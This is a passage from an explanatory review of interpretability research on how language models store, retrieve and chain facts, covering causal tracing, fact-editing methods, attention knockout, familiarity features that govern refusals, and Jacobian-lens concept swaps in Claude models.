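The layer that tracing points to can change when the prompt is reworded, though it shouldn't change much if tracing locates a stored fact. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) tried several prompts on GPT-2 XL in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, a paper about a program for exploring edits. Tracing pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle, it pointed to layer 18 or layer 14, depending on the wording.

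Two of the Eiffel Tower prompts begin with the same three words. A position can't draw on later ones, so in a clean run the activations at "Tower" are identical in both prompts, and so are the weights that produced them. If both peaks were at the name, the peak's shift from layer 16 to layer 20 must come from how the rest of the prompt uses the name's vector, or from the random noise. Either way, the traced layer depends on more than the stored fact. Benz and colleagues tried only a few prompts, and the results fell within one region of the network, so this is an argument against locating a fact in one layer, but not against locating it at all.

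The components involved may also differ between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced facts in 17 models from four families. In GPT and Llama models, the early feed-forward layers usually had the largest effects at the subject's last token. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models and DeepSeek's Qwen-based models, early attention also had large effects there. A DeepSeek model built on Llama showed the Llama pattern.

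Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention layers, but their experiments give conflicting evidence. In one test, they held the outputs of the layers with the most concentrated effects at their corrupted values. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this reduced the restored effect by 8 per cent for attention and 84 per cent for the feed-forward layers. The reductions in Llama 3.2 1B were almost the same, at 11 and 89 per cent. When the researchers instead set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, removing early attention did considerable harm in Qwen.

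They explain the disagreement by arguing that information can get around a blocked attention layer through other routes. Another possible explanation is that the feed-forward layers in Qwen can't look up a name until early attention has combined its tokens. Removing attention would then prevent recall even if attention stored no facts. The results are also uncertain because, after setting outputs to zero, they counted words related to the subject among the model's top 50 tokens rather than correct answers.

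Park and Jo extended the comparison to masked diffusion models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the words on both sides. They paired LLaDA with Llama 3 8B, and Dream with Qwen 2.5 7B. In all four models, they traced facts to the early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token. LLaDA is better evidence than Dream because its developers trained it from scratch, whereas Dream started from Qwen's weights. The effects were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts about which both kinds of model were equally confident. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly.

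### What an edit leaves unchanged

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits work in only one direction. Editing a fact about the Space Needle doesn't change the model's answer when it is asked for Seattle's iconic landmark. MEMIT has the same limit and needs separate edits for "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". The limit arises because each edit is keyed to the subject's activation pattern, and a prompt that starts from Seattle doesn't produce the pattern for "Space Needle". Unedited models have a similar weakness, the reversal curse, so a one-way edit may resemble the way training stores facts.

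An edit can also leave the consequences of a fact, which researchers call its ripple effects, unchanged. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should also place it in France and give its ticket price in euros. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024) found that editing methods often failed to make these changes consistently. Multi-hop questions, which require one fact to find another, are difficult for the same reason. To say which river flows through the Space Needle's city, the edited model has to retrieve Paris and then use it to look up the Seine. The edit changed only the first step, and its value was not optimised to work as the input to a second lookup.

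These failures are weaker evidence against localised storage than they first appear. The training text may have stated separately that the Space Needle is in Seattle, in Washington State and in the United States, and the model may have stored all three facts. Correctly replacing the first would then leave the other two intact. A failure is more informative if the unedited model derives the consequence from the fact being edited. One could check this by patching the activation that carries "Seattle" and seeing whether the model's answer about the country changes. If it does, but editing the city to "Paris" doesn't change that answer, the edit has bypassed the route the model normally uses to derive the country.

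The way an edited answer develops inside the network suggests that this can happen. Benz and colleagues applied the logit lens to GPT-2 XL's answer about Elon Musk's birthplace. "South", the first token of "South Africa", became the top token at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, the new answer, "Germany", was already the top token at layer 24. This is a single example, and the edit's new value was optimized by gradient descent to make "Germany" likely, which might explain why it appeared so early. Still, the model processes the edited answer differently from the one it learned in training.

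Whether an edit succeeds can also depend on how the model produces its answer, especially when the answer is long. When Park and Jo edited a diffusion model to say that Lionel Messi plays for "Inter Miami", they chose the new value with both words blank. During generation, however, the model fills in one word first and then has to predict the other from a half-filled answer, which the edit had not prepared for. As answers got longer, the success rate fell much more than in ordinary language models. Including half-filled answers when choosing the value recovered most of the loss.

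### What else an edit disturbs

Even when each edit succeeds, the damage from many of them accumulates. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that repeated edits to GPT-J increasingly changed its answers about other subjects. Models edited with ROME forgot almost three times as many earlier edits as those edited with MEMIT, but MEMIT also increasingly disturbed unrelated facts. A single ROME edit can even ruin a model. When Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose fiftyfold. If the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, the denominator in ROME's formula can become far too small, which makes the change to the model's weights enormous. Later versions of ROME correct this.

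Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, found that edits to encyclopedic facts harmed mathematics and programming much more than general language ability. They attribute this to estimating the covariance matrix from Wikipedia, which protects the activation patterns produced by encyclopedic text but not those produced by equations and code. Estimating the matrix from text that the model itself generates, starting from a random token, protects more of these patterns. They tested this with AlphaEdit, which confines changes to directions that the covariance matrix marks as unused. After 20,000 edits, Qwen3-8B solved 79.9 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems with the new matrix and 10.9 per cent with the Wikipedia one.

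The weights these editing methods change to alter facts are therefore also weights the model relies on for arithmetic. This supports the view that storage within a layer is distributed, with each fact spread over many weights and each weight serving many purposes. It doesn't show whether a fact is spread over many layers.

The number of layers a fact occupies is harder to settle. Tracing effects cover broad and varying ranges of layers, and edits succeed at almost any layer, as one would expect if many layers contributed to an answer. But models with different designs and training objectives show their largest feed-forward effects in roughly the same region and at the same token, which one would not expect if facts were stored uniformly across all layers. A fact may well depend on a group of early-to-middle feed-forward layers whose contributions vary from fact to fact. This localisation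 is precise enough to guide an experiment, but not to identify a layer from which one could delete the fact.

To find where training stored a fact, researchers would need a record of how the weights changed. An edit leaves such a record in the finished weights, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains how a rank-one change can identify the edited layer. Ordinary training leaves no such record because it adjusts every layer over a vast number of examples. Researchers could instead add a new fact by ordinary training on varied text, save the weights before and after, and reset one layer at a time to its earlier weights. If the model lost the fact only when they reset a few particular layers, and its unrelated answers survived, those layers would hold what the training had added. The result would apply to a fact learned late by an already trained model, which might be stored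 in a different place from facts learned at the beginning.

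## How a question about one fact is answered inside the model

A model should continue "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". It makes this prediction at the last position, "by", but the company's name is at the start of the prompt, and only attention can move information between positions. An attention head could copy the name to the last position, where later layers could look up the owner. Alternatively, the model could look up many facts about the company at the name's position, which has no access to the later words "is owned by", and select the right fact afterwards.

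In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found evidence for the second route in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They describe three steps. In subject enrichment, early feed-forward layers add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at the last token of its name. In relation transfer, attention carries information about the relation to the last position in the prompt. In attribute extraction, attention heads in the upper layers use that information to extract the right attribute from the name's vector.

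### Putting a name together

The vector at the last token of a name starts as the embedding of that token alone, which can be misleading. "Diana, Princess of Wales" ends in "Wales", and even "Diana" could refer to the Roman goddess of the hunt, as Google's PAIR research group points out. The early layers have to combine the tokens before the model can retrieve anything about the princess.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, traced this process by having a model describe its own intermediate vectors. They ran Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on Meta's LLaMA, on the name and saved the vector at its last token after a given layer. They then gave the model a second prompt, which listed three other names with short descriptions and ended in the placeholder "x". They replaced the vector for "x" at the same layer with the saved one, and the model continued the pattern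 by describing whatever the saved vector represented.

Given vectors from the first three layers, the model described Wales, the country. The vector from layer 4 produced a description of a title held by queens, and the one from layer 5 produced the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. The layer 6 vector produced a description of Diana herself, including her dates, marriage and humanitarian work. Over these layers, the vector had gradually incorporated information from earlier tokens in the name.

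The second prompt contained nothing else about Diana, so the vector at layer 6 must have been specific enough to identify her. It needn't have contained the biographical details, because the remaining layers of the second run could have added them. Across 200 well-known and 200 obscure names, the descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers, though they were much less similar for the obscure names.

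Attention is at least partly responsible for joining a name's tokens together. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used activation patching on Google's Gemma 2 models and found attention heads in early layers that merge a name into its last token. Google DeepMind's interpretability team observed more generally that early layers specialise, though not completely, in processing recent tokens.

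### Adding the subject's attributes

Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vector at the end of a name to see what it contains. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron", "comics" and "Stark". They then collected Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject, removed common words, and measured what share of the vector's top 50 tokens appeared in the remaining text. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent, far higher than at other positions in the prompt.

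The embeddings can't account for most of this. When the researchers averaged the embeddings of a name's tokens, the share was 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J. When they set the feed-forward outputs at the end of the name to zero for ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 XL, the share at layer 40 fell by about 88 per cent. Removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

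The measure counts associated words, which aren't always facts. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Some of the increase may also come from the vectors moving into coordinates that the logit lens can read.

Enrichment may also use fewer layers than this experiment suggests. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looks for the smallest set of layers that a name's vector has to pass through for the model to answer correctly, such as by completing "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". Most of the model's layers aren't in this set, but removing any that are harms the computation. The name's vector seems to go through several necessary changes, separated by layers that aren't needed for this fact.

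It is harder to establish whether the vector contains the answer itself. Companies' chief executives are a good test, because linear maps almost never recovered their names from GPT-J's vector for the company. Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched that vector into a new prompt that asked for the chief executive, and GPT-J produced the right name 47.8 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a linear probe. They counted an answer as correct if the name appeared within 20 tokens after patching at any layer. The experiment doesn't show whether the vector contained the name in a form that the probe couldn't extract, or only identified the company, with later layers looking up the name.

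### Blocking attention to find the route

To find out when information reaches the last position, Geva and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions, a method they call attention knockout. They added $-\infty$ to the query–key score of each blocked pair. The exponential of that score is zero, so the pair gets no attention weight and the head divides its attention among the remaining positions. Attention knockout tests which connections between positions the answer depends on, rather than which activations can restore it, as causal tracing does.

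Information that can't cross at one layer may cross at the next, so the researchers blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject's name in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the last position before the information about the subject does, and the order was similar in prompts that mention the relation first.

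The method can miss a route if the information has already moved to a third position before the blocked layers. But it shows that some of the information still travels directly from the name to the last position in late layers, so the model can't simply be copying the name to the last position in the early layers and doing everything else there.

### Extracting one attribute

If the late transfer delivers the answer itself, the attention output at the last position should already favour "Apple". Geva and colleagues multiplied each attention module's output by the unembedding matrix and compared the highest-scoring token with the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, the two matched in at least one layer for 68.2 per cent of prompts, compared with 31.3 per cent for feed-forward outputs.

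Blocking attention to the subject's name reduced the attention layers' extraction rate to 30.2 per cent, and blocking all the other positions, including the last one, reduced it to 31.5 per cent. When attention was restricted to the end of the name and the last position, the rate was 44.4 per cent. The right answer had an average rank of about 1,000 in the name's own vector, so the heads weren't just passing on its most prominent attribute. Extraction also depended on enrichment, since the rate fell by up to half when the researchers gave the later attention layers an early version of the name's vector.

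The heads' own weights may hold part of the fact. If $e$ is the embedding of a token in the name and $u_x$ is the unembedding vector of token $x$, then

$$u_x \cdot W_O W_V e$$

measures how strongly a head's fixed matrices connect the two. For 30.2 per cent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, some head connected a token of the subject's name to the answer strongly enough to place the answer in its top ten. In GPT-2 XL, 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network, contained such connections. This is only an approximation, because in a real run these heads receive the enriched vector and not the raw embedding. But it is evidence that feed-forward layers aren't the only place where the model connects subjects with attributes.

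### Several partial votes for one answer

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that fact retrieval in Pythia 2.8B is less selective than the three steps might suggest. Several components each raise the logits of many tokens, and the right answer ends up with the highest logit because more of these components raise it.

They measured each component's effect using the fact that logits are sums. Ignoring normalisation, a head at position $t$ adds

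$$a_{t,s}\; u_x \cdot (W_O v_s)$$

to the logit of token $x$ through the information it copies from position $s$. This makes it possible to separate what a head gets from the subject's name from what it gets from the relation.

For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", attention heads that the researchers call subject heads raise the scores of tokens related to the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads raise the scores of many country names, almost regardless of which building the prompt mentions. Mixed heads use both the subject and the relation. Feed-forward layers at the last position also raise the scores of many countries, without favouring Italy.

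Suppose one head adds 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and another adds 2 to those of "Italy", "Spain" and "France". "Italy" then has a logit of 4 and each of the others has 2. If these were the only tokens, "Italy" would have a probability of 71 per cent, although neither head ranks it above all its alternatives. Doubling both contributions would raise this to about 95 per cent, because the softmax exaggerates differences between logits. A model can therefore favour the right answer even when its heads also add a good deal to the logits of wrong answers, as long as different heads add to different wrong answers.

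Some subject heads contribute the same attribute whatever the prompt. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". The increase is too small to make "basketball" the top answer when other components raise the scores of countries, but such increases help explain why a model's most probable wrong answers often include other facts about the subject.

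Chughtai and colleagues used a small set of hand-written prompts and kept only those where the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens. They found similar components in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia, but in larger models the relation heads seemed to depend more on the subject. They measured direct contributions to the logits, which leave out any effect a component has by changing a later component's input.

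The route they found runs only from subject to attribute, because the model adds information about the subject at the subject's name and the heads extract attributes from there. Chughtai and colleagues think this partly explains the reversal curse, though the evidence is indirect.

### Knowledge circuits

Measuring separate contributions doesn't show which connections between components the model needs. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for a small subnetwork, or circuit, that could recall facts on its own. They treated heads and feed-forward layers as points in a graph, with a connection wherever one component's output contributes to another's input. They removed the connections one at a time and calculated

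$$S(e) = \log P_{\text{with } e}(\text{answer}) - \log P_{\text{without } e}(\text{answer}).$$

If removing connection $e$ lowered the answer's log-probability by less than a set threshold, they left it out permanently.

In GPT-2 Medium, circuits with less than a tenth of the model's connections placed the right answer among their top ten tokens 73 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the full model. Random circuits of the same size failed on every relation. On facts not used to build the circuits, the average was 47 per cent, slightly above the full model's 44 per cent.

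The results varied widely around that average. For the languages of countries, the circuit scored 75 per cent, compared with 16 for the full model. For the colour of the inside of a fruit, it scored only 13 per cent, compared with the full model's 93. Yao and colleagues suggest that removing other components sometimes removes noise. The failures show that a circuit built from some examples of a relation can leave out connections required for other examples.

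The circuits included mover heads, which carry information from the subject to the last position, and relation heads, which attend to the words for the relation. In GPT-2 Medium and Large, the components for a fact were spread across heads and feed-forward layers at many depths, while in TinyLlama, a small Llama-type model, they were more concentrated. Yao and colleagues conclude that heads and feed-forward layers encode knowledge together. The experiment is better evidence that heads are needed for recall than that they store facts, because removing a head that only carried the answer would also make the circuit fail. The connections that Geva and colleagues read directly from the heads' weights are stronger evidence of storage.

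### What newer models add

The evidence for the complete three-step account comes from GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021), and the evidence for partial votes comes mainly from Pythia (2023). Ferrando and colleagues found a similar sequence in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models (2024), where later heads again moved attributes from the name to the last position. According to *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have also isolated the information about the relation at the last position and transferred it to other prompts. The paper itself finds that the breadth of a relation's possible answers predicts how concentrated its features are in individual heads.

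The evidence on models released in 2025 covers only parts of the sequence. Rohweder and colleagues could usually read a country's capital from the country's vector in OLMo-3-7B, as one would expect after enrichment, but they could not usually read a person's father from the person's vector. Choe and colleagues found that early attention plays a larger role in Qwen-based models, which suggests that the first step may depend more on attention in some newer designs. Neither result shows the order in which the relation and the subject reach the last position. Most of the strongest models of 2026 are closed, so only their developers can run the knockout experiments on them.

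### Registering whether a name is familiar

The model has no attributes to retrieve for an invented basketball player called Wilson Brown. Ferrando and colleagues found features in Gemma 2 that respond to whether the model recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few features from a very large set.

They first asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a subject known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each feature, they then calculated

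$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}},$$

the difference between how often it was active on known and on unknown names. A feature's final score was its lowest across the four types of subject, so it had to work for all of them. To find features for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction.

The features that best distinguished known names from unknown ones were in the middle layers. The known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-name feature on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the unknown-name features were active more often on these, as expected.

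These features affect whether the model answers. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model, it refused almost all of 100 questions for each type of subject. The added vector was about twice as long as the residual-stream vector itself, so this doesn't show what happens at normal strength. Their second test is more informative. For every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, they removed the part that could write in the feature's direction $d$, a vector of length 1:

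$$W_{\text{new}} = W - W d\, d^\top .$$

Here the rows of $W$ are the vectors it can add to the stream. The model then refused much less often. The features came from the version of the model before chat training, so chat training seems to have used a distinction the model already represented.

Whether a name is familiar also affects how the model extracts attributes. Two heads in layers 18 and 20 that normally extract them attended less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature made them attend less even to known ones. The effects on refusals and attention were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model, and the main findings were also reproduced in Llama 3.1 8B.

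### When the default refusal fails

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to refuse to answer questions by default. Lindsey and colleagues traced a circuit in which "can't answer" features are active whenever the assistant is about to reply to a question, unless features for known entities suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognises the name and answers "Basketball", but it declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person.

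A simplified version of the circuit is $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - k)$, where $k$ is the activation of the known-entity features and $c$ is the activation of the "can't answer" features. An unfamiliar name gives $k = 0$ and $c = 2$, so the model refuses. A famous name might give $k = 3$ and $c = 0$, so the model answers. But $k$ measures familiarity with the name, so $c$ is still zero when the model doesn't know the requested fact about a famous person. Other components still raise the logits of plausible answers, and the model outputs one of them.

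This seems to have happened when Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named a famous paper on image classification that he didn't write. The researchers also caused such an error by activating the known-entity features for Michael Batkin, and the model answered that he plays chess. In Gemma 2, strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown.

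The two teams may have found different parts of one mechanism. The attribution graphs for Haiku hold attention patterns fixed, so they can't show the effect on attention that Ferrando and colleagues measured in Gemma. The Haiku examples are also individual cases chosen because the method worked on them, so they don't establish how many invented answers come from this circuit.

Recall can also go wrong at a later step, even when the name is familiar. When GPT-2 invented an answer, Yao and colleagues found either no effective mover head in the circuit or one that selected the wrong information.

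A better warning of a wrong answer would depend on the particular question. In an earlier Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that is active at the end of the user's question and also on text about undisclosed or unknown information. Given a question the model goes on to answer wrongly and one it answers correctly, the feature distinguishes them about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

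Training a model to refuse questions it would get wrong works less well when its wrong answers draw on what it knows about the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes these errors from those unrelated to such knowledge. After training on 1,000 errors of the second kind paired with refusals and 1,000 unchanged correct answers, models refused only 28 per cent of the questions that had produced subject-related errors. Training on subject-related errors raised this only to 33 per cent. The paper attributes the difficulty to the model's activations during these errors, which vary with the subject and so give it no common pattern for learning when to refuse.

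## How facts are chained without writing out the steps

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The prompt doesn't mention Texas, and the model writes nothing before its answer, so if it works out the state first, it must do so in its activations. It could also answer this two-hop question without identifying Texas if it had memorised the endings of similar sentences in training.

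Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both a multi-step route and a shortcut in an attribution graph. In the multi-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital. Together, these features raised the score of "Austin". The shortcut linked Dallas directly to Austin.

To check the graph, the researchers suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the capital-naming features, and the model named other states' capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming features made it output words that weren't capitals.

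The researchers also replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. They identified the features for California in a version of the prompt about Oakland, then ran the Dallas prompt again with the Texas features suppressed and the California ones activated. The model answered "Sacramento". Later layers had evidently used whichever state was represented, even though the prompt still said Dallas. Some replacements, all of them places other than US states, needed stronger activation to change the answer.

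The swap doesn't show how much the shortcut normally contributes. Suppose the route through Texas adds 3 to the logit of "Austin" and the shortcut adds 1. Replacing Texas with California would leave "Austin" with 1 and give "Sacramento" 3, so the model would answer "Sacramento" although the shortcut still worked.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Part of the computation that leads from "Dallas" to "Austin" may run through the graph's error terms, which nobody can interpret. Because the graph holds attention patterns fixed, it can show what an attention head copied from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the head attended to "Dallas", which is also part of how the model answers the question.

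Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also sorted the features into groups such as "Texas" by hand.

The suppression tests are not a fully independent check on the graph. The researchers hold the activations up to a chosen layer at their altered values, so effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Beyond that layer, an influence that the graph traces through several features may not exist in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important check, which makes the output "Sacramento" better evidence than the weakened Texas features. But results from one prompt can't show how often a model represents the intermediate step.

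### Finding the intermediate step with the Jacobian lens

Anthropic's researchers later tested this on more prompts and newer models with the Jacobian lens, which doesn't need a substitute model. As described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, it estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$ they calculate one matrix,

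$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

and apply it to an activation before the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The derivative measures how a small change to the vector at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ would change the final vector at position $t'$. The average covers all positions $t$, all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and 1,000 passages of ordinary text. Averaging keeps the effects that a concept has across many contexts and reduces those specific to a single prompt.

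The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. Suppose the unembedding vector for "spider" is $(1, 0)$, but a middle layer represents spiders along $(0, 1)$ and later layers swap the two coordinates. For the activation $(0, 3)$, the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. The Jacobian lens first applies the matrix that swaps the coordinates, so it gives "spider" a score of 3.

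Researchers train the tuned lens to predict the model's final output, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps. In one two-hop prompt, the answer was "red" and the unstated intermediate step was Mars. The Jacobian lens showed "color" in earlier layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but it produced word fragments in the layers before them. The tuned lens showed "red" from about 38 per cent of the way through the network.

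### Swapping one concept for another

Each token has a Jacobian-lens vector at each layer, which is its row of $W_U J_\ell$. To replace a concept $s$ with a concept $t$, the researchers put the two vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ and compute

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. If the activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it contains 0.5 and 3 afterwards, and everything at right angles to the two vectors stays the same.

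Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", it answered "6". Across 50 prompts that required combining two facts, such swaps made the new answer the model's first choice in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

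The vector for "spider" might already partly encode "8", in which case swapping the animal would directly swap the answer. To check this, the researchers compared the layers at which swapping the animal and swapping the number took effect. The animal swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent of the network's depth. This fits a model that first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs.

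The researchers also tested whether Jacobian-lens vectors matter more than other representations of the same concept. For 90 two-hop prompts, they averaged activations from several texts that implied the intermediate concept and subtracted the average over all concepts. They split the result into a combination of up to 25 Jacobian-lens vectors and a remainder. The Jacobian-lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers prevented it from changing the concept's Jacobian-lens coordinates in later layers. A probe could therefore read the concept mostly from parts of the activation that have little effect on the answer.

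### One concept for several questions

To chain facts, a model must represent the intermediate concept in a form that the next lookup can use, whatever the question asks about it. The researchers tested this by swapping "France" for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The same swap gave the right answer for China each time.

The swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, which covered countries, months, animals and numbers, with four types of question for each. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of the 48 trials with countries and none of the 48 with numbers. Without the countries, the success rate was 24 per cent, so the evidence for a representation that serves many different questions comes largely from countries.

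Swaps tended to fail when the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens. The model may process small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for the number tokens.

Another experiment used passages in languages that the prompt never named. When a question followed a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author the model named from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and the old currency from the peseta to the franc. But when the researchers asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly all answers to questions about the language and hardly affected the continuations. The model seems to represent the language in more than one way, and to use the version that the lens detects when it looks up other facts about the language.

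### Suppressing the J-space

The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding a few Jacobian-lens vectors with positive weights. The limit is usually 25 vectors, about as many as are noticeably active at once. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10 per cent of its variance.

To test what this part does, researchers removed the ten most active Jacobian-lens directions at every token position in a range of layers of Sonnet 4.5. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so as not to remove the answer it was about to give. The model normally answered nearly all of the 50 two-hop prompts correctly, but its accuracy fell almost to zero when the directions were removed over the widest range of layers. Most next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

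Several other tasks hardly suffered, including multiple-choice exam questions, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and finding an answer in a given passage. The paper concludes that the model can still do tasks solvable by factual recall. However, accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. The tasks that hardly suffered let the model recognise an answer among options or copy it from the prompt, so they don't show that it can still recall a fact unaided. Some trivia questions describe their subject instead of naming it, which adds a step and may explain part of the fall. But the country swaps also changed answers to questions about a single fact, so the J-space can matter for those too.

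On school mathematics problems, the ablation reduced accuracy much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Once an intermediate result is in the text, later positions can read it from there.

The lens also has limitations. It has vectors only for single tokens, so it shows "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot", and it lists concepts without showing how they relate to one another. Some of its lists make no sense to a human reader, and those from the first third of the network are mostly noise. The researchers don't know whether those layers lack such concepts or the lens fails to find them. The researchers also can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

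For longer names, one method gets a vector by averaging the activations from passages that end just before a given word. Swapping the vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But this method sometimes skips to the final answer, as the tuned lens does.

### When the second lookup comes too late

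Ravfogel and colleagues cite earlier research, including 2024 papers by Yang and colleagues and by Biran and colleagues, as evidence that language models struggle with multi-hop questions. When models succeed, they may combine the facts internally or go more directly from question to answer, without representing the intermediate fact. Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect score on 50 prompts suggests that newer models can handle simple chains of well-known facts, but the prompts were written for one experiment and are weak evidence about obscure facts or longer chains.

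One likely reason for failure is the order of the layers, as the title of Biran's paper, *Hopping Too Late*, suggests. Suppose a model with 40 layers adds Austin to the vector for "Texas" in layers 5 to 15 when a prompt mentions Texas by name. In the Dallas prompt, it may not identify Texas until layer 20. By then the early layers have finished at every position in the prompt, and attention can't send a result from layer 20 back to layer 10. The model can answer only if a later layer also connects Texas with Austin, or if it has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. If this is right, editing the stored capital of Texas in an early layer should often leave the answer to the Dallas question unchanged.

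Arithmetic shows how a chain of steps uses up layers. When Opus 4.5 computed $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$ without writing anything first, the Jacobian lens ranked 21 highest at around 71 per cent of the network's depth, 42 about 8 percentage points deeper, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the intermediate numbers affected the answer at those depths.

### What a chain costs in parameters

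Ravfogel and colleagues extended their single-fact theorem to questions such as "Who is the teacher of Anna's dentist?" The facts are again random one-to-one pairings, now between people. With $N$ people, $R$ relations and $k$ steps, there are $R^k$ questions about each person. They proved that a transformer can answer all of them in any of three ways.

In the first, the model has $k$ layers, one for each step. Each feed-forward layer has a neuron for every person-relation pair, so its width grows with $NR$, the number of facts. The embeddings stay small, but every layer needs its own copy of all the facts, because a later step can't go back to an earlier layer.

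The second way also takes $k$ layers but puts the answers to all $R^k$ questions in each person's embedding. Each layer then discards the answers that the next relation rules out. The third way is to write out the steps. The model then needs only one layer, and each embedding holds only the person's direct connections. The table gives the sizes for 1,024 people and ten relations, calculated from the formulas in the proofs.

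| Method | Layers | Embedding width, two steps | Embedding width, four steps | Main neurons in the widest layer, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All facts in every layer | $k$ | 21 | 23 | 10,240 |
| All answers in the embedding | $k$ | 1,007 | 100,009 | 100,000 |
| Steps written out | 1 | 120 | 124 | 100 |

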